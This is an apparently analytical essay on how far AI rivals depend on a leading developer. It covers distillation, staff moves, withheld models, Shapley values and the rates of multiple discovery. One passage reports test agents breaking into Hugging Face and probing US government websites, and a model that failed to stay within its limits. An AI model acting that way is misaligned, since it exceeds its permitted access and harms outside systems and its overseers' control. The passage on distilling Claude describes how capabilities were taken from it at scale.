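DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. By that measure, MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty of exchanges with Claude to learn from, but DeepSeek had too few to account for much of its progress.

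Anthropic later told US lawmakers in a letter that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

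The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies of distillation and call it the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also say it makes development significantly faster, but they don't say by how much.

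The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They list the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out months after R1. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of R1 and V3. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, so DeepSeek may well have used them for the original R1. But most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek caught up with o1.

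Anthropic also has reason to make distillation look important. It supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and critics of those restrictions cite Chinese progress as proof that they don't work. Anthropic answers that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It says it traced the accounts through technical records, which in some cases matched individual researchers at the Chinese companies. That is decent evidence of who used the accounts, but little evidence of how much the answers they collected improved the companies' models.

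This view is also awkward for a company that justifies its existence by saying that powerful AI is coming regardless. If Chinese developers depend on American models, some of the competitors that make AI seem inevitable are close because companies like Anthropic are ahead of them. Anthropic can reply that OpenAI and Google would have been at the frontier without it, and that Chinese developers would have learned from them.

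The reply has some force. The agencies say that the Chinese companies drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. Operators who switch that quickly would not be stuck for long if one target disappeared. Distillation therefore makes S large for American developers as a group but smaller for any one of them, roughly the difference between learning from the best model available and learning from the next best.

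DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them on its answers. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 per cent on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, against R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (49.1 against 71.5), and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition (55.5 against 79.8). A rival that looks close on one test may therefore be much further away on another. Epoch AI warns that distilled models are especially likely to do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere.

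### Staff who take what they know with them

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety team for DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that Irving soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, arguing that DeepMind should build much larger language models. GPT-3 supported that argument when it came out the following year, and DeepMind put more resources into these models. It is not known how much effect either the memo or GPT-3 would have had without the other.

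Anthropic is the extreme case, since its founders included a large part of the OpenAI team behind GPT-3 and the scaling laws. It reached the frontier within a few years of its founding. Without OpenAI, the same people might have done similar work at Google or in universities, but they would not have had OpenAI's chips to learn on.

Researchers also move towards leaders. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Each one who might otherwise have worked for a Chinese developer lowers S. These moves therefore probably bring American rivals closer to an American leader while keeping Chinese rivals further away.

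### New money and new firms

ChatGPT helped OpenAI's rivals more by attracting money than by revealing anything technical. After its release, Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind to build the Gemini models, and Meta committed to catching up. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors began to pay for very large models only after ChatGPT showed they could earn the money back. OpenAI now gives competition as a reason for moving fast, and much of that competition dates from this period.

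OpenAI had also needed a demonstration, to win an investment that Microsoft was considering in 2019. Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, was the last person it had to convince. In April, OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2. He changed his mind, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Critics conclude that OpenAI might have had no money for GPT-3 if it hadn't scaled up GPT-2 early.

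It is harder to tell whether later companies would have attracted the money anyway. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. One participant in an online debate argued that without Anthropic, Amazon would have had no comparable company to invest in, because so few people knew how to compete with OpenAI. Another asked what would have stopped a new company from hiring those people. They also disagreed about why xAI and Inflection, two AI companies founded after Anthropic, had grown so fast. The first participant thought it was because Anthropic had intensified the race, and the second thought ChatGPT would have been enough. If the second participant is right, OpenAI bears more of the responsibility for their growth and Anthropic bears less.

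### How much of a tenfold gap copying can close

All of these channels help a rival, but a rival also needs computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that copying probably could not make up for a tenfold disadvantage of this kind.

Part of the reason is that leading developers also read smaller developers' papers and can use what they find, so a published method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A rival that learned the leader's method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they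 could simply copy the leader's results.

Distillation is the most one-sided channel, since a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can make a developer several times more efficient. If it makes a rival three times more efficient, a tenfold gap is in effect a little more than threefold. One of the better pieces of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving in this case.

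If copying narrows the gap several times but doesn't close it, Chinese developers would have progressed without the leader, but more slowly. They run their own experiments, train their own models and sometimes publish methods that the leaders adopt. The capability gap has stayed roughly constant in Epoch AI's data. That could be because the leaders' work helps their rivals keep up, but Epoch AI thinks it is more likely because both sides have increased their computing power at the same rate.

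### What rivals did when a leader held back

If rivals are close because of the leader, they should slow down when the leader stops helping them. Leaders have held models back several times, and these episodes can look like experiments that test this view. If a rival still catches up on schedule, it seems not to have needed the leader.

The trouble is that leaders nearly always announce the model they are withholding. Rivals then know that it can be built and roughly how good it is, so withholding closes only some of the channels:

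| Channel | Model kept secret | Model announced but withheld | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | closed | open | open |
| Reconstruction from public clues | closed | partly open | open |
| Distillation | closed | closed, except through chosen customers | open |
| Movement of staff | open | open | open |
| New money and firms | mostly closed | open | open |

Even if the leader withholds a model and a rival builds a comparable one no later than it otherwise would have, the rival may have needed everything the leader had already published, demonstrated and paid for.

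GPT-2 is the earliest well-known case. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and published a description of its methods, but delayed the release of the full version for about nine months, citing the danger of misuse. Connor Leahy, an outsider, used the description to train his own version, and in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released another. These copies show how well OpenAI's instructions worked, but not how soon anyone would have built such a model without them.

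Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is closer to a fair test of this view. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its assistant, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began to offer Claude more widely in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Claude was not public when ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI could not have trained on its answers. OpenAI therefore produced a comparable product within about half a year without help from the finished model.

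But OpenAI had employed Claude's makers until shortly before and had kept the models they built there. Some critics also suspect that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because it expected competition from Anthropic. If so, Claude led OpenAI to release sooner even though Claude itself was unreleased. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the spring delayed the public's first experience of such an assistant by at most about half a year, until November.

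In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit security flaws. By May the UK AI Security Institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated computer network it had used for Mythos. The two models scored nearly the same on the Institute's expert tasks, though Mythos did better on ExploitGym.

A month is too short for OpenAI to have heard about Mythos, changed its plans and trained a new model. GPT-5.5 must have been well under way before the announcement, so the timing is good evidence that keeping Mythos from the public did little to delay a similar model from OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have had such a model by then without Anthropic, because the two companies had spent five years competing for the same customers and researchers and watching each other's releases.

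The restriction probably mattered more for developers that rely on distillation, because they could not query Mythos at scale. Anthropic warned lawmakers in a letter that distillation from its other models would still help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. Anthropic has since found one case of illicit distillation that involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Withholding a model seems to delay a distiller only until the leader releases something similar.

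OpenAI has held back more than once since then. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after agents it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause, after agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

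Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. DeepSeek put out an experimental version of its V4 Flash on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Neither can have been a response to the pauses, because both companies must have started work long before. No one outside OpenAI can say whether Gemini 4 Argon matches GPT-6.1 Astra without comparable test results for both. If a new training run takes about three months, a rival that changed its plans when it heard that OpenAI had shelved the model would not have a resulting model until the end of December 2026.

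## The view that credit does not depend on who else was waiting

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus from the other. Sempere argues in *Shapley values*, an essay for charitable donors, that each man's counterfactual difference was therefore about zero. Yet if neither had lived, the world would have lacked calculus, at least for a while.

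Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when each of several causes would have been enough to bring it about. Suppose the leader and its rival finish their models on the same day. Either model alone would have given the world the capability, so neither developer made a difference to whether the world got it, although the two together did.

The blog post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives a recent example. In December 2020, Western regulators authorised Covid vaccines from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna. Without any one of them, the world would still have had the other two, but it would be strange to tell all three teams that they had achieved almost nothing. (A commenter doubts that vaccines were so easy to replace, since America, China and Russia would not have freely accepted one another's. Similarly, if a bank refuses to let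 a Chinese model near its software, a Chinese rival is no replacement as far as that bank is concerned.)

Subtraction can also give too much credit. Suppose two people founded the leading developer. One raised the money, the other trained the models, and neither could have managed alone. If the capability is worth 100, subtraction gives each founder credit for all 100, because it would not exist without either of them, and the total comes to 200.

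This sort of double counting can lead to bad choices. In an example that Sempere borrows, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project that does 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because it would have failed if either had not paid. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore choose it, and the world will get 15 units instead of 20.

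Each of these subtractions correctly describes what would have happened without one party, but the answers aren't shares of a total, so they need not add up to one.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Suppose the capability in the invented case is worth $1 billion a month until it becomes obsolete, five years after 1 January. The world gets 60 months of use with the leader and 54 without it, because the rival's model arrives in July. If 60 months count as 100, the leader alone would provide 100, the rival alone 90, and the two together 100. Subtracting what the world would have without each developer from what it has with both gives the leader 10 and the rival 0, which leaves 90 credited to neither.

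The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, shares out the whole 100. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, works out what each adds on joining, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Imagined order of joining | Leader adds | Rival adds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, then rival | 100 | 0 |
| Rival, then leader | 10 | 90 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

The order in the table is not chronological. In the second row, the rival provides everything from July onwards and the leader adds the six months before that. The result is the same as splitting equally the 90 that either developer could have provided, and giving the leader the 10 that only it could provide.

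By the same method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and the two founders each get 50 instead of 100. Sempere explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four simple conditions. The shares must add up to the total, equal parties must get equal shares, and a party that would add nothing, whoever else had joined, must get nothing. The value of two steps taken together must equal the sum of their separate values.

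Sempere applies the rule to a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. If it hadn't, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, and the department has no other use for that money. The charity gets credit for $750,000 and the department for $250,000. In another example, ten people each release a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, and all the damage is done as soon as the first copy is out. Under subtraction, none of the ten is to blame, because the other nine would have released theirs anyway. Under the Shapley value, each gets a tenth of the blame.

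Anyone who uses this rule still has to estimate when the rival would have finished without the leader. If the rival would have needed nine months more than observers think, it would have provided 45 months of use on its own, or 75 out of 100. The leader's counterfactual difference then rises from 10 to 25, and its Shapley value from 55 to 62.5. A mistake about the rival's date therefore changes the Shapley value half as much as it changes the counterfactual difference.

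### How close an act came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. In their example, a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made the difference, but if five had switched sides, each of the other six would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, no changes are needed, and each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

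Suppose the outcome is that the world has the capability by December. The leader was not decisive, because the rival would have finished in July. Removing the rival makes the leader decisive, so k is 1 and the leader's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If two rivals would have finished by December, it is 1/3.

The leader's degree of responsibility depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is that criminals had the capability in March, it is 1, because no rival could have brought that about. If the outcome is that they had it in December, it is 1/2 whether the rival was one day or ten months behind, because the formula includes the number of substitutes but not how long the world would have waited for them.

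Degrees of responsibility are not shares either, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out another weakness, which can be illustrated with three developers. Suppose they cause a harm that would have been avoided only if the largest of them and at least one of the other two had held back. Each has a degree of 1/2, because one other developer would have had to hold back before its own choice became decisive. But the largest developer had to hold back for the harm to be avoided, while either of the smaller ones could have gone ahead if the other two had held back. The Shapley value reflects this difference. It gives the largest developer 2/3 of the responsibility and the others 1/6 each.

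Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what they knew. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A leader that thought it equally likely that it had one rival or none would have a degree of blame of 3/4 for the December outcome. It could reduce this by persuading itself that a rival was certain to finish. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know, which would make such self-deception less useful.

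### The leader did it and the rival did not

Both formulas still make the leader's credit depend on who else was waiting. Removing that dependence requires asking who actually caused the outcome.

Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim was perfect, so without Suzy's throw his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Still, hardly anyone would deny that Suzy broke it.

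A definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl gives the same result. Under this definition, an observer can test whether a throw was a cause by imagining other circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw passes the test. Billy's throw would pass too if the observer imagined that Suzy had not thrown, but the definition also requires that the throw still make a difference when the observer holds fixed what actually happened between the throw and the breaking of the bottle. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle does not break even if Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

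Suppose a software firm fixed a security hole in February with the leader's model. The leader helped to cause that repair, but the rival did not, because the firm never used the rival's model, however close it was to completion. In August, when firms can choose between the two models, each developer helps to cause the repairs that firms make with its model.

Adding up how much people used each model gives a very different total from adding up the time saved. If 70 per cent of users stay with the leader after July, its model provides 43.8 of the 60 months' worth of use, or 73 per cent. The leader can defend that figure by knowing only who used which model, without knowing when its rival would have finished if the leader had not existed.

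In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) warns that the verdict depends on how the situation is modeled, and that there is not always a right model. If a model of the bottle includes only the two throws and the breaking, both children are causes. Billy is ruled out as a cause only when the model also includes which rock hit. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because it makes people argue about which description of the world is better. For the repairs, the better description clearly includes which AI model the firm used. It is less clear what to include when the question is who made AI companies worth investing in.

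Causation in this sense also has no degrees. The firm's own engineers were causes of the February repair too, as were the Google researchers who invented the Transformer. Deciding how much credit each deserves requires another criterion, such as how hard the work was or what the people doing it intended. The table shows the leader's credit on each measure, assuming that every rival would have finished on 1 July. The degree of responsibility is again for the world having the capability by December.

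| Measure of the leader's credit | No rival | One rival | Two rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 55 | 40 | 19 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Actual cause of the repairs made with its model | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### How much of a discount people apply

In Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments about villages that build ships, most participants rated craftspeople as less responsible when they were easy to replace, but the reduction was fairly small. Participants in the first experiment rated responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. The fitted model's predicted rating was about 88 for a craftsperson with no possible replacement, 77 with one, 70 with two and 66 with three, so having three possible replacements lowered the rating by about a quarter.

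The formula 1/(k+1) would have cut it by three-quarters. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches people's judgements "at a qualitative level". These results are consistent with that, since responsibility falls with each replacement and the first makes the most difference. The size of the fall does not match the formula, but the comparison is rough because participants moved a slider for each person rather than dividing a fixed amount of credit.

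Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half judged craftspeople and half judged gears in a machine, some of which had spares that could have done the same job. The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. Craftspeople with four replacements who were probably free got an average rating of 63, compared with about 70 if all four were probably busy. The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, varied how likely the person or gear that did the work had been to be available. Participants gave clearly more responsibility to more reliable gears, but availability had no clear effect on how they judged people.

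Wu and Gerstenberg's model fitted the average ratings of craftspeople well, with correlations of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.92 in the three experiments. The first correlation is weaker support for the model than it looks because, as Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge, participants might simply have thought that everyone is less responsible when more people are around. The second experiment is better evidence against that explanation, because ratings changed with the replacements' availability even when their number stayed the same. The model also had some freedom to fit the data, since its best estimate of the chance that a busy craftsperson would step in was 25 per cent in the second experiment and zero in the third.

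Some participants did not apply the discount that appears in the averages. Of the 150 who judged craftspeople, 45 best fitted a model in which every contributor gets the same rating regardless of replacements, which is roughly what the view in this section recommends. One participant explained that the builders "all had the same importance" because the ship needed all three trades.

The experiments are harder to apply to AI developers. A replacement in the villages could do the job immediately and equally well, so participants never had to judge a replacement who would arrive six months late. They also knew exactly how many replacements there were. And since they judged gears, which nobody thanks, much as they judged people, they were probably judging causal roles more than deciding who deserved thanks.

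### The excuse that somebody else will do it

The mouse experiment by Falk and Szech concerns a harm that people chose to cause. According to Wu and Gerstenberg, participants were more willing to have a mouse killed in a market than on their own, and they felt less responsible when more people could have taken their place.

This is consistent with people using replaceability as an excuse, but it does not show that replaceability explains the whole difference. Trading in a market differs from deciding alone in other ways. For instance, traders have to bargain, and they may find killing a mouse more acceptable if they see other people agree to it. Someone's willingness to cause a harm also does not measure how responsible they are for it.

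If every trader goes ahead because another trader would, each is right that refusing would not save the mouse, but only because the others are using the same excuse. AI companies that keep going because somebody else would are in much the same position.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. One week, each bandit takes one villager's entire meal. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, even though the bandits together have emptied every bowl. Glover answers that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person who commits one has caused a hundredth of it.

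That is a good reply to a company that says its own contribution to a shared harm is too small to matter. It does not directly answer a leader that points to a waiting rival, because the rival has not yet contributed to the harm. If one bandit empties a bowl of beans while another stands behind him ready to do the same, only the first has contributed. If only those who contributed share the blame, he gets all of it. The leader likewise cannot pass half the blame for the March thefts to a rival whose model nobody had used.

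Replaceability could still matter in deciding whether the leader acted wrongly. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions do not settle moral questions, because the definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. Their example is President Truman, who was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Deciding whether he was wrong to drop the bombs also requires considering his alternatives and what they would have led to. The leader's alternatives include withholding its model, and what that would have led to depends on the rival. Somebody can therefore hold that the leader caused the thefts regardless of who was waiting, and still need to know about the rival to judge the leader's decision.

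### Should a rival get credit for waiting?

The Shapley value gives the rival 45 out of 100 even if the rival hears the leader's news on 1 January, cancels its project and never releases anything. The same thing happens in Sempere's own hiring example, in which an organisation has three equally qualified applicants for a job that would produce 100 units of good. The organisation gets credit for 75 units and each applicant gets credit for about 8.3, including the two it turns down.

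A defender could reply that the rival was useful as a backup, since nobody knew for certain before January that the leader would finish. This is a fair point, but it does not justify 45. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of finishing, there was a 10 per cent chance of needing a backup worth 90. The backup was then worth 9, assuming the rival was sure to finish.

Another difficulty is that the shares depend on who counts as a separate party, even when nothing else changes. So far the leader has been one party, with a share of 55. If its two indispensable founders count separately, they get 20 each and the rival gets 60, so the leader's side falls to 40. If instead the rival and its indispensable investor count separately, they get 15 each and the leader gets 70.

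Sempere finds the same effect in an example about vaccinations. A government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends reminders raises the number by 500,000. The charity gets credit for half of the increase, or 250,000 vaccinations, if the government counts as one party. If the government counts as ten separate organisations that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. Sempere expected the charity to look less cost-effective than the government once he counted government bodies separately. The charity was still more cost-effective, at $2.20 per vaccination compared with $17, so the choice of which parties to count can change a party's credit severalfold without changing the ranking.

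Leaving idle rivals off the list would avoid giving them credit, but it would give the leader too much. In the invented case, the leader would get all 100, including the use that people make of the rival's model after July. The Shapley value works best when several parties took part and nobody can separate their contributions, as with the two founders. It works much less well for dividing credit between a developer that did something and one that could have done it but didn't.

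### Credit and decisions need different measures

Subtraction is the right method for a leader that has not yet finished and is deciding how much more to spend. Finishing in January instead of leaving the capability to the rival would give the world six extra months of it, worth $6 billion. The leader's Shapley value would be 55 per cent of $60 billion, or $33 billion. If the leader treated this as the benefit of finishing, it would be willing to spend $30 billion to add $6 billion. Counting the repairs that firms make with its model would mislead it even more.

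*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* originally called the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about such cases. Commenters disagreed, and the post's author eventually conceded that it was the wrong tool and edited the post. One of their examples has three teams that could each try to develop a vaccine. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, trying costs 2, and the world gains 8 if at least one succeeds:

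| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

Each team's Shapley value, after costs, is one third. If every team goes ahead whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will try and the world will gain only 1. The third team raises the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, which is worth 1 but costs 2, so it should stay out.

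Subtraction can go wrong here too. If each team assumes that the other two will certainly try, all three will stay out and the world will gain nothing. The post's author saw this as a serious fault in counterfactual reasoning. A commenter replied that the teams would have made a factual mistake, because each would be assuming that the others had decided to try when they were really making the same calculation. That seems right, but the teams would still have to predict one another, which is hard. In reply, the post's author quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion, from an earlier discussion of Sempere's essay, that people should use Shapley values when the other parties' decisions are still "live". Even then, as the example shows, Shapley values can lead all three teams to go ahead.

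Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe another way judging contributions one at a time can fail. A farmer wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field, and it takes two people to lift one. The first worker alone would lift nothing, and if the farmer assumes that the next would achieve as little, she will never hire anybody. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works for mosquito nets, because the next net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when nothing happens until enough people have joined.

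The main examples for this view are harmful customs that people follow because everyone else does. Footbinding in China lasted for about a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. That minority could not have formed without the first families to stop, even though they may have seemed to achieve nothing while most people carried on.

A pause in AI development could work the same way. If one of five similar developers pauses, the other four carry on and the capability arrives on nearly the same date. Subtraction then gives the pause almost no value. If all five paused, the delay could be long. The first developer to pause may also make it easier for a second to pause. An accurate subtraction would include that effect, but doing so would require knowing how likely the others were to follow.

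Côté and Steuwer think that the Shapley value could in principle deal with such cases, but that people rarely have the information it requires. The farmer knows that two workers can lift a lump, but nobody knows in advance how many families must give up a custom before it collapses, or how many AI developers must pause before the rest join them. The commenter who discussed the vaccine teams made a simpler suggestion, that small groups with the same goals should talk and decide together who does what. AI developers do not all have the same goals, so they would also need a way to check that the others had kept their word.

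## How often a discovery has a second discoverer

Like Newton and Leibniz, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray reached the same discovery at about the same time, and both filed papers for a telephone with the patent office on the same day. If most discoveries are like these, a leading AI developer probably has a rival close behind and so gets little credit under the time-saved formula. If such pairs are rare, anyone who says that a rival would have done the same work anyway needs evidence about that rival.

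### Lists of double discoveries

*Multiple discovery* means that two or more people or teams make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later collected more than 260 cases. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he thought that all discoveries were "in principle multiples" and that only those made once needed a special explanation. Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented independently by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

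The economist Matt Clancy objects that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. Their compilers looked for pairs and did not count discoveries with only one discoverer. A list of 148 pairs would cover most of science if there had been 200 discoveries, but almost none of it if there had been 200,000. The compilers also had to decide when two ideas were the same, and critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

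Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also admitted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many competent teams it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of teams, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

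The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished. This accidentally created something close to an experiment, because other people later made the same discoveries without being able to learn from his. Merton could fairly count this as evidence that science did not need Cavendish, but the later discoveries sometimes took a long time. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current now known as Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm did not publish it until 1827. If Cavendish had published, the world could have had the law up to 46 years earlier.

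### Rates for ordinary research

To get a rate, researchers have to start with a whole population of projects and look for second discoverers. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several such attempts. The oldest is Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in spring 1966. Of these, 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said that it had already happened with their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of losing any given project to somebody else was about 2.5 per cent.

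*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) has much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps the structure secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit nearly the same protein before either structure becomes public, neither can have copied the other's finished work. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. Once a team had finished its work, the chance that a competitor would publish first was 2.9 per cent.

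Hill and Stein asked 822 of the biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of losing the race at 27 per cent, more than three times the actual rate of 8.1 per cent for comparable projects, which ended up in the most prestigious journals. They overestimated the danger despite knowing their field well, and AI researchers who feel a rival close behind them could be making the same mistake.

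Painter and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2011, authors in evolutionary medicine introduced 3,488 new technical words that others went on using. In 197 cases, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery was nearer 2 or 3 per cent.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side, as if the two shared the credit. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a medical database. Dividing by its 29.3 million papers gives about 0.04 per cent, but most of those papers could not have qualified, because the method requires at least five citations for each paper and enough citing articles available in full. If only one paper in a hundred could have qualified, the rate would be nearly 4 per cent. The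 method is therefore useful for finding pairs to study but a poor guide to how common they are.

The lowest figure, 0.02 per cent, comes from US patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy gets the 0.02 per cent by comparing these with about 6.3 million successful applications. This rate probably misses many rivals, since an inventor who hears that somebody else was first may never apply.

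Clancy also tried a different set of patent records, which show how often examiners rejected an application because an earlier patent already covered the idea. From these he estimates that later inventors reinvent at most 8 per cent of patents within ten years. He doesn't trust the number much, because it leaves out people who searched the records and gave up, and it may include people who copied an existing patent and hoped nobody would notice.

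### Why famous inventions give a higher rate

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, got a very different answer by starting with important inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases (55 per cent), including 72 (38 per cent) in which at least two inventors had succeeded or come close. The figures varied little between types of technology, and the share with a parallel effort did not change much over time.

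Potter thinks his rate is higher mainly because important problems attract more inventors. That is probably right, but he also counts more generously. His broadest category requires only a written description of a workable idea, even if nobody built it. The transistor therefore qualifies, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working transistor with the materials of his day, and nobody did until Bell Labs, so he was not a replacement for Bell Labs.

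The count of 72 is more useful for judging replaceability, but it doesn't measure how long the world would have waited without the first inventor. Hill and Stein's races include only teams that finished within months of each other, while Potter's successes can be years apart and involve different machines. For example, Carl Gustaf de Laval built one type of steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built another in 1884.

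Potter tried to exclude inventors who had copied, so he left out Thomas Hancock, who apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But people can influence one another without copying. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied patents by engineers developing mobile phone standards, because those engineers' meetings left full attendance lists. When inventors from different firms had attended the same meeting, the chance that their patents were similar was up to about five times higher, though still at most 2.3 per cent. The meetings may not have caused all of this increase, since engineers who go to the same meetings may already be working on the same problems.

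AI researchers also read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so a near tie between two AI developers is weaker evidence about what either would have done alone than one between two scientists who had never heard of each other.

### From a yearly chance to a long wait

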